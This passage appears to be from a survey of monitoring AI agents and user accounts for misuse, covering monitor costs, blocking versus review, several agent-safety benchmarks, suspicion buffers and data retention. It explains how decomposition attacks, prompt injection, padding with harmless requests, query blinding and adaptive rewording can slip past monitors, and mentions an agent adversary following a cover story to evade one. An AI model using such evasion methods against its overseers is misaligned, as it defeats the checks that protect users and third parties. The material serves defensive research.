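or about 100 times as much. Doubling the length of the session roughly quadruples the cost. Sessions of this size are common: *AgentBrew* (2026) reports that real tool-using traces frequently exceed 100,000 tokens, because a single call may return a full web page or a long list of query results.

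The table compares some ways to spend less on monitoring. It omits the monitor's instructions and answers, which add to the cost of every run.

| Method | Tokens read | Possible loss |
|---|---:|---|
| Reread at every message | 10,050,000 | None, if the model can use the full length |
| Reread at every tenth message | 1,050,000 | Up to nine messages pass before a check |
| Read new messages plus a 100-token summary | about 120,000 | Details missing from the summary |
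| Windows of 50 messages, overlapping by 10 | 120,000 | Links between distant messages |
| Read once at the end | 100,000 | Any chance to intervene |

**Caching** lowers the price of rereading without removing any text. When a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the model's provider can reuse its work on that part. Anthropic's second stage benefits because its prompt differs from the first stage's only in the final instruction. The saving disappears if the earlier text changes, for example when the agent's software replaces old messages with a summary.

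AgentTrust also caches verdicts, so if exactly the same context and action come up again before the stored entry expires, it returns the earlier verdict without calling a model. This is safe only if nothing relevant has changed outside the trace. For example, a cached verdict that allowed sending code to a private repository would permit a leak if somebody had since made the repository public.

**Incremental reading** gives the monitor only what is new. AgentTrust divides the context into blocks and compares them with those from the previous check. If less than 20% has changed and all the changes are at the end, it sends the language model the new text and a summary of its last verdict, with an instruction not to analyse that earlier evaluation again. Otherwise it sends the whole context. Yang simulated 100 sessions of 50 turns each, in which 89% of checks met both conditions, and estimated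 an 87% reduction in tokens. The simulation never called a language model, so it didn't test whether incremental reading makes the verdicts worse.

A monitor that reads a session in parts and carries forward a summary may still miss misuse. Suppose it classifies the retailer's session as a routine export after message 5 and summarizes it that way. At message 8, it receives the upload and that summary. If the summary doesn't mention that backup-3.zip contains the customer records, the upload looks harmless. The monitor has to choose which details to keep before it has read how they will be used, and an attacker can exploit this by leaving the revealing step until last.

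AgentBrew's method for managing an agent's own memory keeps more of the session, with the three most recent steps in full and a summary of up to 500 words for each earlier step. A monitor could do the same, but it would cost more to run, and even a long summary may omit a file name that turns out to be important.

**Splitting** divides a long trace into windows that the monitor reads separately. With windows of 50 messages that overlap by 10, any two messages up to 10 places apart appear together in at least one window. But if the agent copies the records at message 30 and uploads them at message 150, no window contains both actions. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a more careful method, designed to assess the quality of traces rather than to find misuse. The method looks for places to cut that don't separate actions from their results,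 and it carries a running memory from one window to the next. That memory helps connect distant actions but has the same weakness as any summary.

### Blocking, asking and reviewing later

When a score reaches the threshold, the operator can block the tool call, hold it while a person decides, alert a reviewer while the session continues, or leave the trace for later review.

Blocking is the only one of these that prevents harm without waiting for anyone, but it also interrupts legitimate work. Claude Code reduces the interruption by telling the agent why it was blocked and letting it look for a safer way to proceed, so a mistaken block usually leads to one retry. This works well when the agent has made an error, but a malicious user can use the explanation to find a version of the request that passes.

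When a coding agent pauses for approval, it usually asks its user, who is the adversary in a case of misuse. Even honest users are poor reviewers. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had little to lose in a test environment, so people may be more careful with their own systems, but the decline over a session is probably real. For the retailer, the right person to ask would be whoever is responsible for the customer database.

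Anthropic also lists sending data outside the user's environment among the actions the monitor is meant never to approve. The user can still switch to another mode or run the command by hand, so the rule protects users from their agents much more than it protects other people from the user.

Alerting a reviewer avoids interrupting honest users, but the agent can keep acting during the review. An agent that makes two requests a second will make 1,200 in the ten minutes a reviewer might need to open and read the case. AgentTrust's "review" verdict avoids this because it pauses the action until a person or a second policy has decided.

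Later review is the least disruptive because the monitor can read the finished trace with the best available model, and nobody has to wait for the answer. The company can then close the account, warn the victims, cancel stolen passwords and restore deleted files from a backup. But some harms can't be undone by then. As Pramod and colleagues point out, nobody can recall stolen data. The retailer's customers can change a password in minutes, but they will keep most of their addresses and phone numbers for years. Files without a backup are lost, and money that a thief has already moved to another account is often lost too. People may also have answered fraudulent emails.

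It therefore makes sense to base the response on whether the action can be reversed. Claude Code already partly does this. It allows file reads and edits inside the project without consulting the monitor, partly because version control makes the edits easy to review, but checks shell commands and web requests before they run. In the retailer's session, a monitor following this principle would allow the export and compression but hold the upload at message 8, before the customer records leave the company.

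## Do session monitors recognise misuse, and in time?

Holding the upload protects the retailer's customers only if the monitor reacts before the upload runs. Pramod and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark tests this by checking whether a monitor's first flag falls inside the harm window. It contains about 6,200 traces, and they used it to compare 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen use prompted ordinary language models, and three use guard models, which are classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

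### The traces and the harm window

For the decomposition attacks, Pramod and colleagues started from 582 harmful and 583 harmless lists of user requests from an existing dataset, DecomposedHarm. Each harmful list splits one goal into three to thirteen requests that seem innocent, with a median of seven. The lists contain no replies, so Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open model from Google, wrote what the agent said it would do, its tool calls and the output of every tool, without any tool being run. In a harder version of the 582 harmful traces, unrelated harmless requests separate some of the harmful ones.

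The prompt injection traces began as recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent doing office, banking, travel or messaging tasks comes across a planted instruction. Pramod and colleagues cut each recording at about the point where the agent reads the instruction and used Gemma to write the rest. The agent obeys the instruction in 1,881 traces. The other 947, in which it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task, serve as the harmless traces.

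One of the decomposition traces shows how the harm window works. Over 72 messages, a user leads an agent through an attack on a company's staff. The agent looks up the staff portal, drafts an email that appears to come from the IT department (message 14), and creates an email account. At message 25 it commits to sending the email to employees. It then collects passwords from the replies and logs in to the portal. At message 67 it commits to mailing financial data to the attacker, and it does so with a tool call at message 68. The harm window runs from message 25 to message 68. It doesn't open when the agent drafts the email, because the draft does no harm unless it is sent.

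The end of the window comes mostly from DecomposedHarm, which marks the request that makes the harmful goal achievable. To find the start, Pramod and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 each trace, without showing it the goal or the existing mark, and had it pick the first message in which the agent announces an action that is harmful in itself. The median window is ten messages long for decomposition attacks. For injections it is two messages: the agent's announcement that it will obey and the tool call that follows.

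### Telling harmful traces from harmless ones

The table gives results with Gemma 4 as the monitor. Recall is the highest each monitor achieved while flagging at most 10% of harmless traces.

| What the monitor reads and rates | Decomposition AUC | Decomposition recall | Injection AUC | Injection recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One agent message, rating the action in it | 0.904 | 78% | 0.921 | 82% |
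| Whole conversation, rating all the tasks together | 0.960 | 96% | 0.521 | none possible |
| Whole conversation, rating the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94% | 0.985 | 99.7% |
| Extracted quotes, rating the agent | 0.953 | 93% | 0.990 | 99.5% |

Reading the whole conversation reduces the share of decomposition attacks that a monitor misses from 22% to about 4%. Pramod and colleagues compared the first two monitors on nine models, and the one that read the whole conversation had the higher AUC on all of them. Mixing in harmless requests lowered recall by only one to five percentage points.

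The first row is higher than might be expected from the argument about harmless-looking steps, probably because an agent's action can reveal more than the user's request. The row may also be inflated, because Gemma could see the harmful goal while writing the agent's messages and its wording may have given some of the attacks away. Pramod and colleagues checked for this by having Gemma rewrite 50 harmful traces without the goal, and the AUC after eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. But they ran this check on the monitor that reads the whole conversation, and 34 of its 40 first flags fell on user messages, which were identical in both versions. The check is therefore weak evidence about a monitor that reads only the agent's messages.

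On injections, the second monitor drops from the best AUC to roughly chance. It rates how malicious the tasks in the conversation are, and every injection trace contains a malicious task, including the harmless traces in which the agent ignores it. Gemma gave 63% of those harmless traces the top score of 10. Any threshold that produces flags therefore flags at least 63% of harmless traces, so the table gives no recall for this monitor. The third monitor reads the same text but rates what the agent is doing. An agent that ignores a planted instruction and books the user's hotel is doing nothing wrong, so the score stays low.

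A second pair of prompts shows the same effect. A prompt from earlier research, used to rate the stream of user messages and tool outputs, had an injection AUC of 0.511. When Pramod and colleagues added the agent's messages and asked about its latest action instead, the AUC rose to 0.852.

The monitor's AUC was only 0.521 because it reacted to injections whether or not the agent obeyed them. It would probably have scored much higher if the harmless traces had contained no planted instructions. An operator that wants to know who is sending injections might prefer this monitor, but one that stops a session at every flag would interrupt many users whose agents had behaved well. For misuse by the user, rating the action instead of the tasks lowers the AUC by only 0.008, so a company that needs one monitor for both threats loses very little by choosing one that rates the action.

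The guard models fell between these results. Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.913 on decomposition attacks and 0.803 on injections, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had 0.897 and 0.634. Replacing Llama Guard's list of forbidden content with one written for the benchmark raised its AUC on decomposition attacks to 0.928 but left its AUC on injections unchanged. Pramod and colleagues attribute this to the guards' training, because no content category describes an agent acting on an instruction that its user never gave.

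Small models judged conversations well but actions less well. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had an AUC of 0.941 on decomposition when it rated the tasks together. Its AUC was 0.814 when it rated the agent's action on injection traces, compared with 0.984 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

### When the first flag comes

The seven configurations in the main comparison detected 78% to 96% of decomposition attacks, but their first flag fell inside the harm window in only 14% to 50% of harmful traces.

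Even these figures are optimistic, because for each configuration Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best timing on the same traces they were scoring. They also reported a stricter version, where they fixed the threshold beforehand using 58 harmless traces set aside for this purpose. The next table shows where the first flag fell in that version, again with Gemma 4.

| Monitor | Before the window | Inside | After | Never flagged |
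|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One agent message | 44% | 33% | 1% | 22% |
| Whole conversation, all tasks together | 89% | 4% | 1% | 6% |
| Whole conversation, current action | 74% | 21% | 1% | 4% |
| Extracted quotes | 52% | 38% | 2% | 8% |

The third monitor put 43% of its first flags inside the window with its most favourable threshold, but only 21% with the threshold fixed in advance. Part of the drop is bad luck, because the fixed threshold turned out to flag 13% of harmless traces instead of 10%. When Pramod and colleagues repeated the procedure 500 times, setting aside a random selection of traces each time, the average was 26%, still below the 33% for the monitor that reads one message. A higher threshold can improve timing by delaying the first flag until the evidence is stronger, but it also misses more attacks.

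Almost all the badly timed flags are early, for two main reasons. One is that the second monitor often flags the user's request just before the agent commits to it. The window can only start on an agent message, so such a flag is scored as too early even though it would stop the attack. When Pramod and colleagues used only this monitor's scores on agent messages, its best timing result rose from 17% to 41%.

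The other reason is that monitors react to preparation. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags from three of the monitors. Eighteen were on steps such as drafting a phishing email, searching for a target's passwords or building a profile of a private individual, none of which opens the window under the labelling rules. Two more were on steps that were already harmful, so the label had been placed too late. The remaining one had no apparent basis.

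#### Is an early flag an error?

Early flags can be treated as errors because a monitor that flags at message 1 interrupts an agent before it has done anything wrong. But Pramod and colleagues also write that flags on preparation count as early because the labels start later, and that the timing score therefore understates detection.

For misuse, the second view is more convincing. The limit on false positives already accounts for the harm that hasty flags do to honest users, because any flag on a harmless trace counts towards that limit. An early flag on a real attack does not, and it stops the attack sooner. If early flags count as successes, the second monitor in the table stopped 93% of the attacks before the agent carried out the final goal, and late flags are hardly a problem.

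However, that calculation depends on which harmless traces the benchmark includes. They are ordinary multi-step jobs, and probably few of them look like preparation for an attack. A company whose customers write phishing emails to train staff would see more false flags at the same threshold. An early flag also gives a reviewer less evidence. At message 14, the phishing trace contains a deceptive draft that nobody has sent, which is a good reason to check the next outgoing email but not to close the account.

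The window closes so late that a first flag at message 67 of that trace would earn full credit, although by then the agent has stolen and used employees' passwords. This seems to matter little in practice, since for monitors that rate the agent's action, most credited flags come near the start of the window.

Timing was much less of a problem with injections. With its threshold fixed in advance, the monitor that rates the current action placed its first flag inside the two-message window in 94% of harmful traces. The harm from an injection begins at a single identifiable point, when the agent starts to obey the injected instructions, whereas in a decomposition attack it builds up gradually, and even careful readers can disagree about where it starts.

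### When the agent refuses

The remaining 1,644 traces test how monitors respond when an attack fails. Pramod and colleagues took 548 harmful decomposition traces and made three copies of each, which end with the agent refusing at the first harmful step, at the step that completes the goal, or somewhere in between.

When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that rate its action still flagged 28% to 48% of the traces with most of the models tested, well above the 10% of ordinary harmless traces that their thresholds allowed. The monitor that rates all the tasks together flagged 82% to 99% with nine of the ten models. It also scored the refusals highly, because a message that declines to help with apparent fraud confirms that the conversation is about fraud. The action-rating monitors hardly ever flagged the refusal message.

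The monitors raised these flags on messages before the refusal. Each copy is identical to the original up to that point, and Pramod and colleagues reused the original scores. The 28% to 48% therefore counts the same early flags on preparation again, in traces where no harm follows, so it is not separate evidence of a second weakness.

Pramod and colleagues count every flag raised before the first harmful step in these copies as a false positive. Since the agent was about to decline anyway, a flag prevents no harm and takes up reviewers' time. *ATBench-Claw*, described in *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026), likewise labels a trace safe if the agent detects a risk and handles it properly. The action-rating monitors distinguish completed attacks from refused ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.76 to 0.91, so the main problem is where the threshold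 is set.

But all these traces come from users who are pursuing a harmful goal and can try again after a refusal. Pramod and colleagues concede that the traces still contain the harmful request, which gives a monitor reason to suspect misuse.

Whether a flag raised after a refusal is false depends on how the company uses it. If the flag is meant to block the agent's next action, it is redundant. If it goes into a record of what the user has tried to do, it is correct, and a company that chose its monitor by this test might get one that ignores failed attempts. Injections are different, because an agent's rejection of an instruction planted in an email is not evidence against its user.

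A refusal by itself is weak evidence of misuse, because models sometimes refuse legitimate requests. The benchmark has no traces in which the agent wrongly refuses an innocent user. The monitor that rates all the tasks together would probably do badly on such traces, because it would treat the mistaken refusal as confirmation of bad intent. Future benchmarks could usefully report refused attacks separately and add wrongly refused users as a control.

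### Limits of the benchmark

Gemma wrote every agent message, simulated every tool output, and was also the monitor in the tables above. Other models produced a similar ranking as monitors, which suggests that Gemma was not simply recognising its own style. But they all read the same traces, so comparing them can't show whether real attacks would look different.

The labels for the start of the window are uncertain too. GPT-5.6 Sol independently labelled 40 of the traces and chose the same message as Claude Opus 5 in 27. Most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all. In 105 of the 1,164 harmful decomposition traces, Claude found no concretely harmful action, and Pramod and colleagues left these traces out of the recall and timing figures.

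A 10% limit on false positives is loose for a company with many customers, and most of these monitors could not meet a much tighter one. At a 2% limit, only one of the six results for the first three monitors in the tables has a usable threshold, because in the other five the monitor gave its top score to more than 2% of harmless traces. A high AUC can conceal this problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested on a quarter of the decomposition traces, had an AUC of about 0.95 but a recall of 55% at the 10% limit. It returned whole-number scores, and a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless traces, so only a threshold of 10 met the limit.

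The benchmark also has no attacker who reacts to the monitor. In a small trial, Pramod and colleagues let Gemma reword flagged traces up to five times, telling it after each attempt what had given it away. At most 5 of 40 attacks escaped. The action-rating monitor, at its usual threshold, missed none of 40 injections and 1 of 40 decomposition attacks. However, Gemma could not change the agent's tool calls or the user's requests, which a real attacker would change first. Pramod and colleagues contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, where a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor with a 1% false-positive rate failed to catch 20 of 40 attacks in any of ten trials. In that test the agent is the adversary and plans its actions to fit a cover story. A human attacker who can steer an agent but not fully control it would probably have a success rate between these two.

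### Predicting harm before it is visible

*PreAct-Bench* (June 2026) treats early flags in the opposite way and tests only whether a monitor can raise them correctly. It contains 1,000 short action sequences in academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life, half of which lead to something unethical. The monitor reads only the steps before the first openly unethical one. In one example, a university department publishes its admission criteria, revises their weights and discusses which applicants suit which staff. Each step is normal, but together they prepare the way for admitting people chosen in advance. Every harmful sequence has an ethical counterpart with the same official task, so a monitor cannot identify the harmful one from its subject matter alone.

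The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. Because half the sequences are harmful, a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.667. The smallest Qwen3 model scored exactly that in all five fields, which suggests it flagged everything.

| Monitor | F1 on steps before the open harm |
|---|---:|
| Human annotators | 0.907 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3Guard, three sizes | 0.18 to 0.26 |

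GPT-5-mini's score of 0.852 is flattering because the model also wrote the sequences. The human result is flattering too, since it covers a sample of 200 sequences and excludes annotators who scored below 0.3. The remaining annotators agreed with one another only moderately.

Models with similar F1 scores can make very different errors. GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the harmful sequences but raised no false alarms. Gemma 3 missed only 14%, but if 8% of all sequences were harmful, about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. No model missed at most 25% of the harmful sequences while also reaching 70% precision at that base rate, although one version of Qwen3 came close, missing 27% with 89% precision.

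GPT-5.4 identified more than two-thirds of the harmful sequences from preparation alone, which suggests that early flags can rest on real evidence. But the models' scores were highest when individual steps looked suspicious and fell as the steps became better disguised. The sequences also have only five to ten steps, so they provide little evidence about long sessions.

Asking a model to reason for longer did not reliably help in either benchmark. In *PreAct-Bench*, the F1 of Qwen3-30B fell from 0.796 to 0.588 with its reasoning mode on. In its written reasoning, the model often assessed steps one at a time or accepted a procedure because it was official. Pramod and colleagues found that prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly raised Gemma 4's AUC on decomposition attacks but lowered Qwen3.6's. Qwen3.6 also produced 38 to 113 times as many output tokens with these prompts. These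 results are compatible with the benefit of Claude Code's two-stage monitor, where the reasoning stage examines only calls that a quick check has already flagged.

### Guard models for whole traces

Ordinary guard models did badly in *PreAct-Bench* and lost much of their accuracy on injections in the October benchmark. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested such models directly on tool-calling traces. It covers 12 kinds of risk, including prompt injection, privacy leaks, invented facts and mismatched tool interfaces. An automated process created its more than 1,000 test cases by inserting a risk at one chosen step of a normal trace. This gives precise labels, but it doesn't test for decomposition attacks, which may contain no single bad step.

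Chen and colleagues found that general-purpose language models did better than specialised guards, and that larger models were not consistently more accurate. According to *Your Guardrails Can't Read JSON*, a blog post about the work, a guard's performance correlated at 0.79 with its skill at reasoning about structured data, the format in which agents write tool calls, but its correlation with resistance to jailbreaks was close to zero. Jailbreak scores therefore give almost no indication of how well a guard performs on agents' traces.

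Pramod and colleagues agree that guards are weak but doubt that reading structured data is the cause. When they gave their guards each message separately instead of merging neighbouring ones, AUC changed by at most 0.019. This is not a strong test of the explanation, because they had already converted the tool calls from structured data into plain lines of text, so the guards may not have faced the difficulty that Chen and colleagues identified.

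*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes guards trained on agent traces. *TraceSafe* evaluated existing guards, as *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) points out, so a specially trained guard could succeed without contradicting its findings. The AgentDoG models have 4 to 8 billion parameters and check whether an agent did anything unsafe at any point in a trace, even if its final reply looks harmless. The laboratory reports that they outperform existing guards on three sets of test traces, including its own, ATBench. The version of ATBench released with AgentDoG has about 2,157 tools and 4,486 turns of interaction.

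AgentDoG also diagnoses each unsafe trace, identifying where the risk came from, how the agent went wrong and what harm resulted. *ATBench* (2026) lists 8 sources of risk, 14 ways an agent can go wrong and 10 kinds of harm. A malicious user is one of the eight sources, and others include instructions planted in web pages, faulty tools and the agent's own errors. The diagnosis could help a company avoid punishing a user whose agent obeyed somebody else. But a high overall score on such a test may come mostly from recognising accidents and planted instructions, so a buyer concerned about misuse would need separate results for malicious users.

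Pramod and colleagues ran their experiments before guards of this kind were available, so nobody has yet scored one against the harm window. The successor, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), also evaluates the entire trace. An operator could run either version repeatedly as a trace grows, to block actions, but a guard's accuracy on finished traces does not predict when it would first raise a flag.

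## What can be detected from one account's history?

An attacker can avoid a session monitor by doing a little of the work in each session, but the sessions may still form a pattern in the account's history. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI threat report in which people used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. The applicants asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as many honest applicants do. To detect the fraud, OpenAI had to consider many such requests together.

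### The precedent in image classifiers

Researchers first tried this kind of memory on image classifiers, programs that name what is in a picture. An attacker can often make a classifier get a picture wrong by altering it very slightly. Without access to the classifier's internals, the attacker has to find the right alteration by trial and error, sending many versions of the picture and watching how the answers change. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries so that the company running the classifier could catch the attacker during this search.

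*Blacklight* (2020), which presents a faster detector of the same type, explains how the earlier detector works. A program converts each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists, and the detector stores the lists. When a new picture arrives, the detector measures how far its list is from the *k* nearest lists in the history. If the distance is small, the user has probably been sending near-copies, which honest users seldom do.

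Because these comparisons took a lot of computation, the detector cleared its history after every detection. It could therefore raise at most one flag per *k* + 1 queries, as *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) points out. With *k* = 50, for example, an attack of 10,000 queries would trigger at most 196 flags, and an attacker with enough spare accounts could continue despite them.

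Chen, Carlini and Wagner also devised attacks, which they called "query blinding", to get past defences like their own. Feng, Hooda and colleagues concluded in 2023 that stateful defences were "not yet secure against black-box attacks", those by people who can't see inside the model. According to Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, an adaptive attack called OARS also defeated a later defence that adjusted its own thresholds.

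Similarity is still a useful signal against one form of misuse. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker rewords a refused request hundreds of times until the model answers one version, and the versions resemble each other much like the altered pictures. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* mentions that Anthropic gives this technique as one reason for keeping customers' conversations. But the parts of a decomposition attack, such as a cover letter and a question about laptops, may have little in common on the surface, so an account monitor needs some other way to decide which old requests matter.

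### Questions that strong models refuse

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues built a set of tests called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to study this problem in language models. They first released the work in June 2025 as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* and later revised it.

As in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the attacker combines a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weak one that doesn't. Here the weak model splits the task into questions for the strong one and assembles the answers. The attacker's gain from the strong model is the "uplift":

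uplift = (share of tasks completed with the attack) − (share completed by the weak model alone)

The defender can link all of the attacker's requests to one account, even if they come from different sessions. The defender aims to block that account before the attacker completes the task, without affecting harmless users.

This set-up requires tasks that the weak model fails and the strong model refuses, and existing tests were unsuitable. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, refused fewer than 0.1% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more dangerous. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on its answer, Claude Sonnet refused it, and the weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs.

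Of 4,800 candidates, 4,042 passed the first filter and 1,227 passed the second. (The paper's appendix gives the number of biology candidates as 7,500.) Only 50 biology questions and 15 cybersecurity questions remained. If we treat the 50 biology questions as a sample of all such questions, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The accuracy of the answer key also depends on the models' agreement, which is used in place of an expert's judgement.

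The attack worked best against the most cautious models. GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions when asked directly, but an improved form of decomposition raised the attacker's score to 50.6%. The best of four jailbreaks reached 18.7%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decomposition raised the score from 3% to 46%, about the same as the best jailbreak.

However, these gains depend on the attacker's own model being weak. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, answered 73% of the questions correctly with or without GPT-5's help. OpenAI could not have prevented the success of an attacker using this model on these questions by monitoring accounts.

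### Judging requests without memory

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested how well a monitor works without memory by giving Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta, single prompts from decomposition attacks and from jailbreaks. The harmful prompts came from the new questions and the harmless ones from WMDP. The table shows the model's AUC before and after extra training on examples of the attack.

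| Monitor | Jailbreak prompts | Decomposed prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3, after training | 0.89 | 0.76 |

An AUC of 0.60 is only slightly better than guessing. The training helped a lot, but the training examples came from the same attacking model as the test examples, and a company would rarely have examples that match its next attacker so closely.

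The test is harder than real monitoring in one respect, because its "harmless" prompts are also about hazardous biology and hacking, while most real requests are about other topics. The results are therefore most relevant to customers such as biologists and security staff, whose ordinary questions look most like an attacker's.

Splitting a task into more parts makes each part look more harmless, and in these experiments it made the attack more successful. But it also leaves more requests under the same account for a monitor to check.

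### Rolling windows and suspicion buffers

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an account monitor has to choose which old requests to keep. A rolling window keeps the latest requests, while a suspicion buffer keeps those with the highest suspicion scores, however old they are. In both designs, a second model reads the stored requests together and decides whether the account is harmful.

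In this invented example, an account makes eight requests over two weeks, each in its own session. A classifier scores each request from 1 to 10, and the monitor can keep three requests in memory. The last two columns list the requests in memory after each step.

| Request | Score | Rolling window | Suspicion buffer |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1. Write a cover letter for a remote programming job | 2 | 1 | 1 |
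| 2. Invent two former employers for a CV | 6 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| 3. Fix a spreadsheet formula | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 4. Explain how to use a laptop in Ohio from another country | 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 1 |
| 5. Translate a recipe | 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 1 |
| 6. Recommend a film | 1 | 4, 5, 6 | 2, 4, 1 |
| 7. Suggest answers during a live job interview | 4 | 5, 6, 7 | 2, 4, 7 |
| 8. Plan a birthday party | 1 | 6, 7, 8 | 2, 4, 7 |

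The rolling window holds the three most recent requests. By request 7, these are for a recipe, a film recommendation and help with an interview, which give no reason for suspicion.

The buffer stores a new request if it has a free place. If it is full, the new request replaces the lowest-scoring one stored, provided the new one scores higher. At request 4, the laptop question replaces the spreadsheet formula. At request 7, the interview replaces the cover letter. The second model then receives requests about invented employers, a laptop in another country and live interview answers, which together could reasonably suggest that someone is applying for jobs under a false identity. A per-request monitor with a threshold of 7 would not have flagged any of the requests.

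The buffer also changes less often than the window. In the example, it stays the same after requests 5, 6 and 8, so the company could reuse the second model's last verdict.

#### What the buffer gained

In the experiment, the buffer held up to 30 requests. The trained version of Llama Guard scored each request, and the second model was either Llama Guard again or the larger Llama 3 70B. If the second model judged an account harmful, the system would refuse all later requests from that account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested this on simulated histories of 10 to 400 requests and measured the AUC.

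| Second model | Single requests | Accounts, with the buffer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, after training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

One column measures how well the model ranks requests and the other how well it ranks accounts, so the two are not quite comparable. A harmful account usually contains several harmful requests, which should make it easier to identify. Llama Guard gained very little from this. Llama 3 70B was worse at judging single requests but considerably better at judging the buffer, probably because connecting several requests takes more reasoning than recognising one bad request.

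The attacker can respond by adding harmless requests, which push the harmful ones out of a rolling window. The rolling window worked well only when a large share of the requests were harmful. The buffer is less affected, but large volumes of harmless requests still degraded every classifier that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested.

This may be because the classifier's mistakes accumulate in the buffer. If it mistakenly gives a high score to 5% of harmless requests, an account with 400 harmless requests will have about 20 that score highly, which would fill two-thirds of the buffer. With 600 requests, they could fill all of it. The buffer of an honest customer who uses the service heavily will also look worse every month, even though the work hasn't changed. A company would therefore need to compare each buffer with those of harmless accounts that make a similar number of requests.

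When the buffer's threshold was low enough to catch 90% of harmful accounts, its precision was between 13% and 19%, so more than four in five flags were wrong. The results table labels one minus precision as the false-positive rate, which is a different quantity. The per-request monitor's precision dropped almost to zero as harmful requests became rarer. However, this comparison is biased toward the buffer, because the buffer flags accounts rather than requests, and the share of accounts that were harmful appears to have stayed the same.

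A buffer also depends on the scores used to fill it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues assume that harmful requests look worse on average than most harmless ones. If an attacker can make every request look ordinary, the buffer will contain a roughly random selection from the account's history, and the second model will have nothing to connect.

#### How far the results apply to agents

These experiments used questions and answers rather than agents taking actions, and the account histories were random mixtures of prompts from the two sets. A real person's requests tend to be part of a project, which might make an attack easier to recognise but would also make some honest projects look suspicious. The results also don't show how often the monitor would have flagged an account before the attacker had all the answers.

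The monitors are also old models, which Meta released in 2024. Newer models still benefit from context, at least within single sessions. In the comparison by Pramod and colleagues, reading the whole conversation raised the AUC on decomposition attacks by 0.033 (for Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5.6 Luna) to 0.089 (for Mistral Small 3.2). A newer second model would probably also do better than 0.86 with the buffer, but an account monitor has to find the related steps among weeks of other work, whereas a session already has them in one place.

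### What an account monitor has to keep

An account monitor needs a stable identity for each user, a stored history and a rule about how long to keep it.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues assume that the provider can trace requests to a stable identifier such as an account. An attacker can open more accounts, so some monitors compare accounts with each other. However, each new account takes time and may require another means of payment. The researchers suggest that providers could make disposable accounts more expensive by adding stronger identity checks, like those banks use.

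A company that builds an app on a language model may send requests from thousands of people through a single account. A buffer of that account's most suspicious requests would mix those of unrelated people, so the provider can't monitor individuals unless the company passes on an identifier for each user.

The history has to include the text of each request, or at least a summary, as well as its score. In the example above, a company that kept only the scores 6, 5 and 4 could not distinguish the job applicant from a novelist asking odd questions about spies. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues that the real disagreement between AI companies is about how much of the original text they need in addition to the signals derived from it.

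OpenAI's retention rule is typical. According to its developer documentation, the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs.

Any fixed time limit makes a suspicion buffer behave partly like a rolling window. If the applicant waits 31 days after inventing the employers, the buffer drops that request even though it has the highest score. A company can avoid this by keeping suspicious content longer than other content. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years under its general policy, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

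A buffer could protect privacy better than a complete log, because the company can delete every request that scored too low to enter it, which in the example is five of the eight. But the three that remain are probably the ones the user would least want a stranger to read, and if the classifier is wrong, the user has done nothing to justify keeping them.

### The privacy objection

Many business customers don't want the provider to keep any of their text, because their requests may contain patients' records, legal advice or unpublished research. Thieves can steal stored text, and courts can demand it. In the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their data. For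 European customers, retention by the provider is also awkward to approve under the EU's data protection law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

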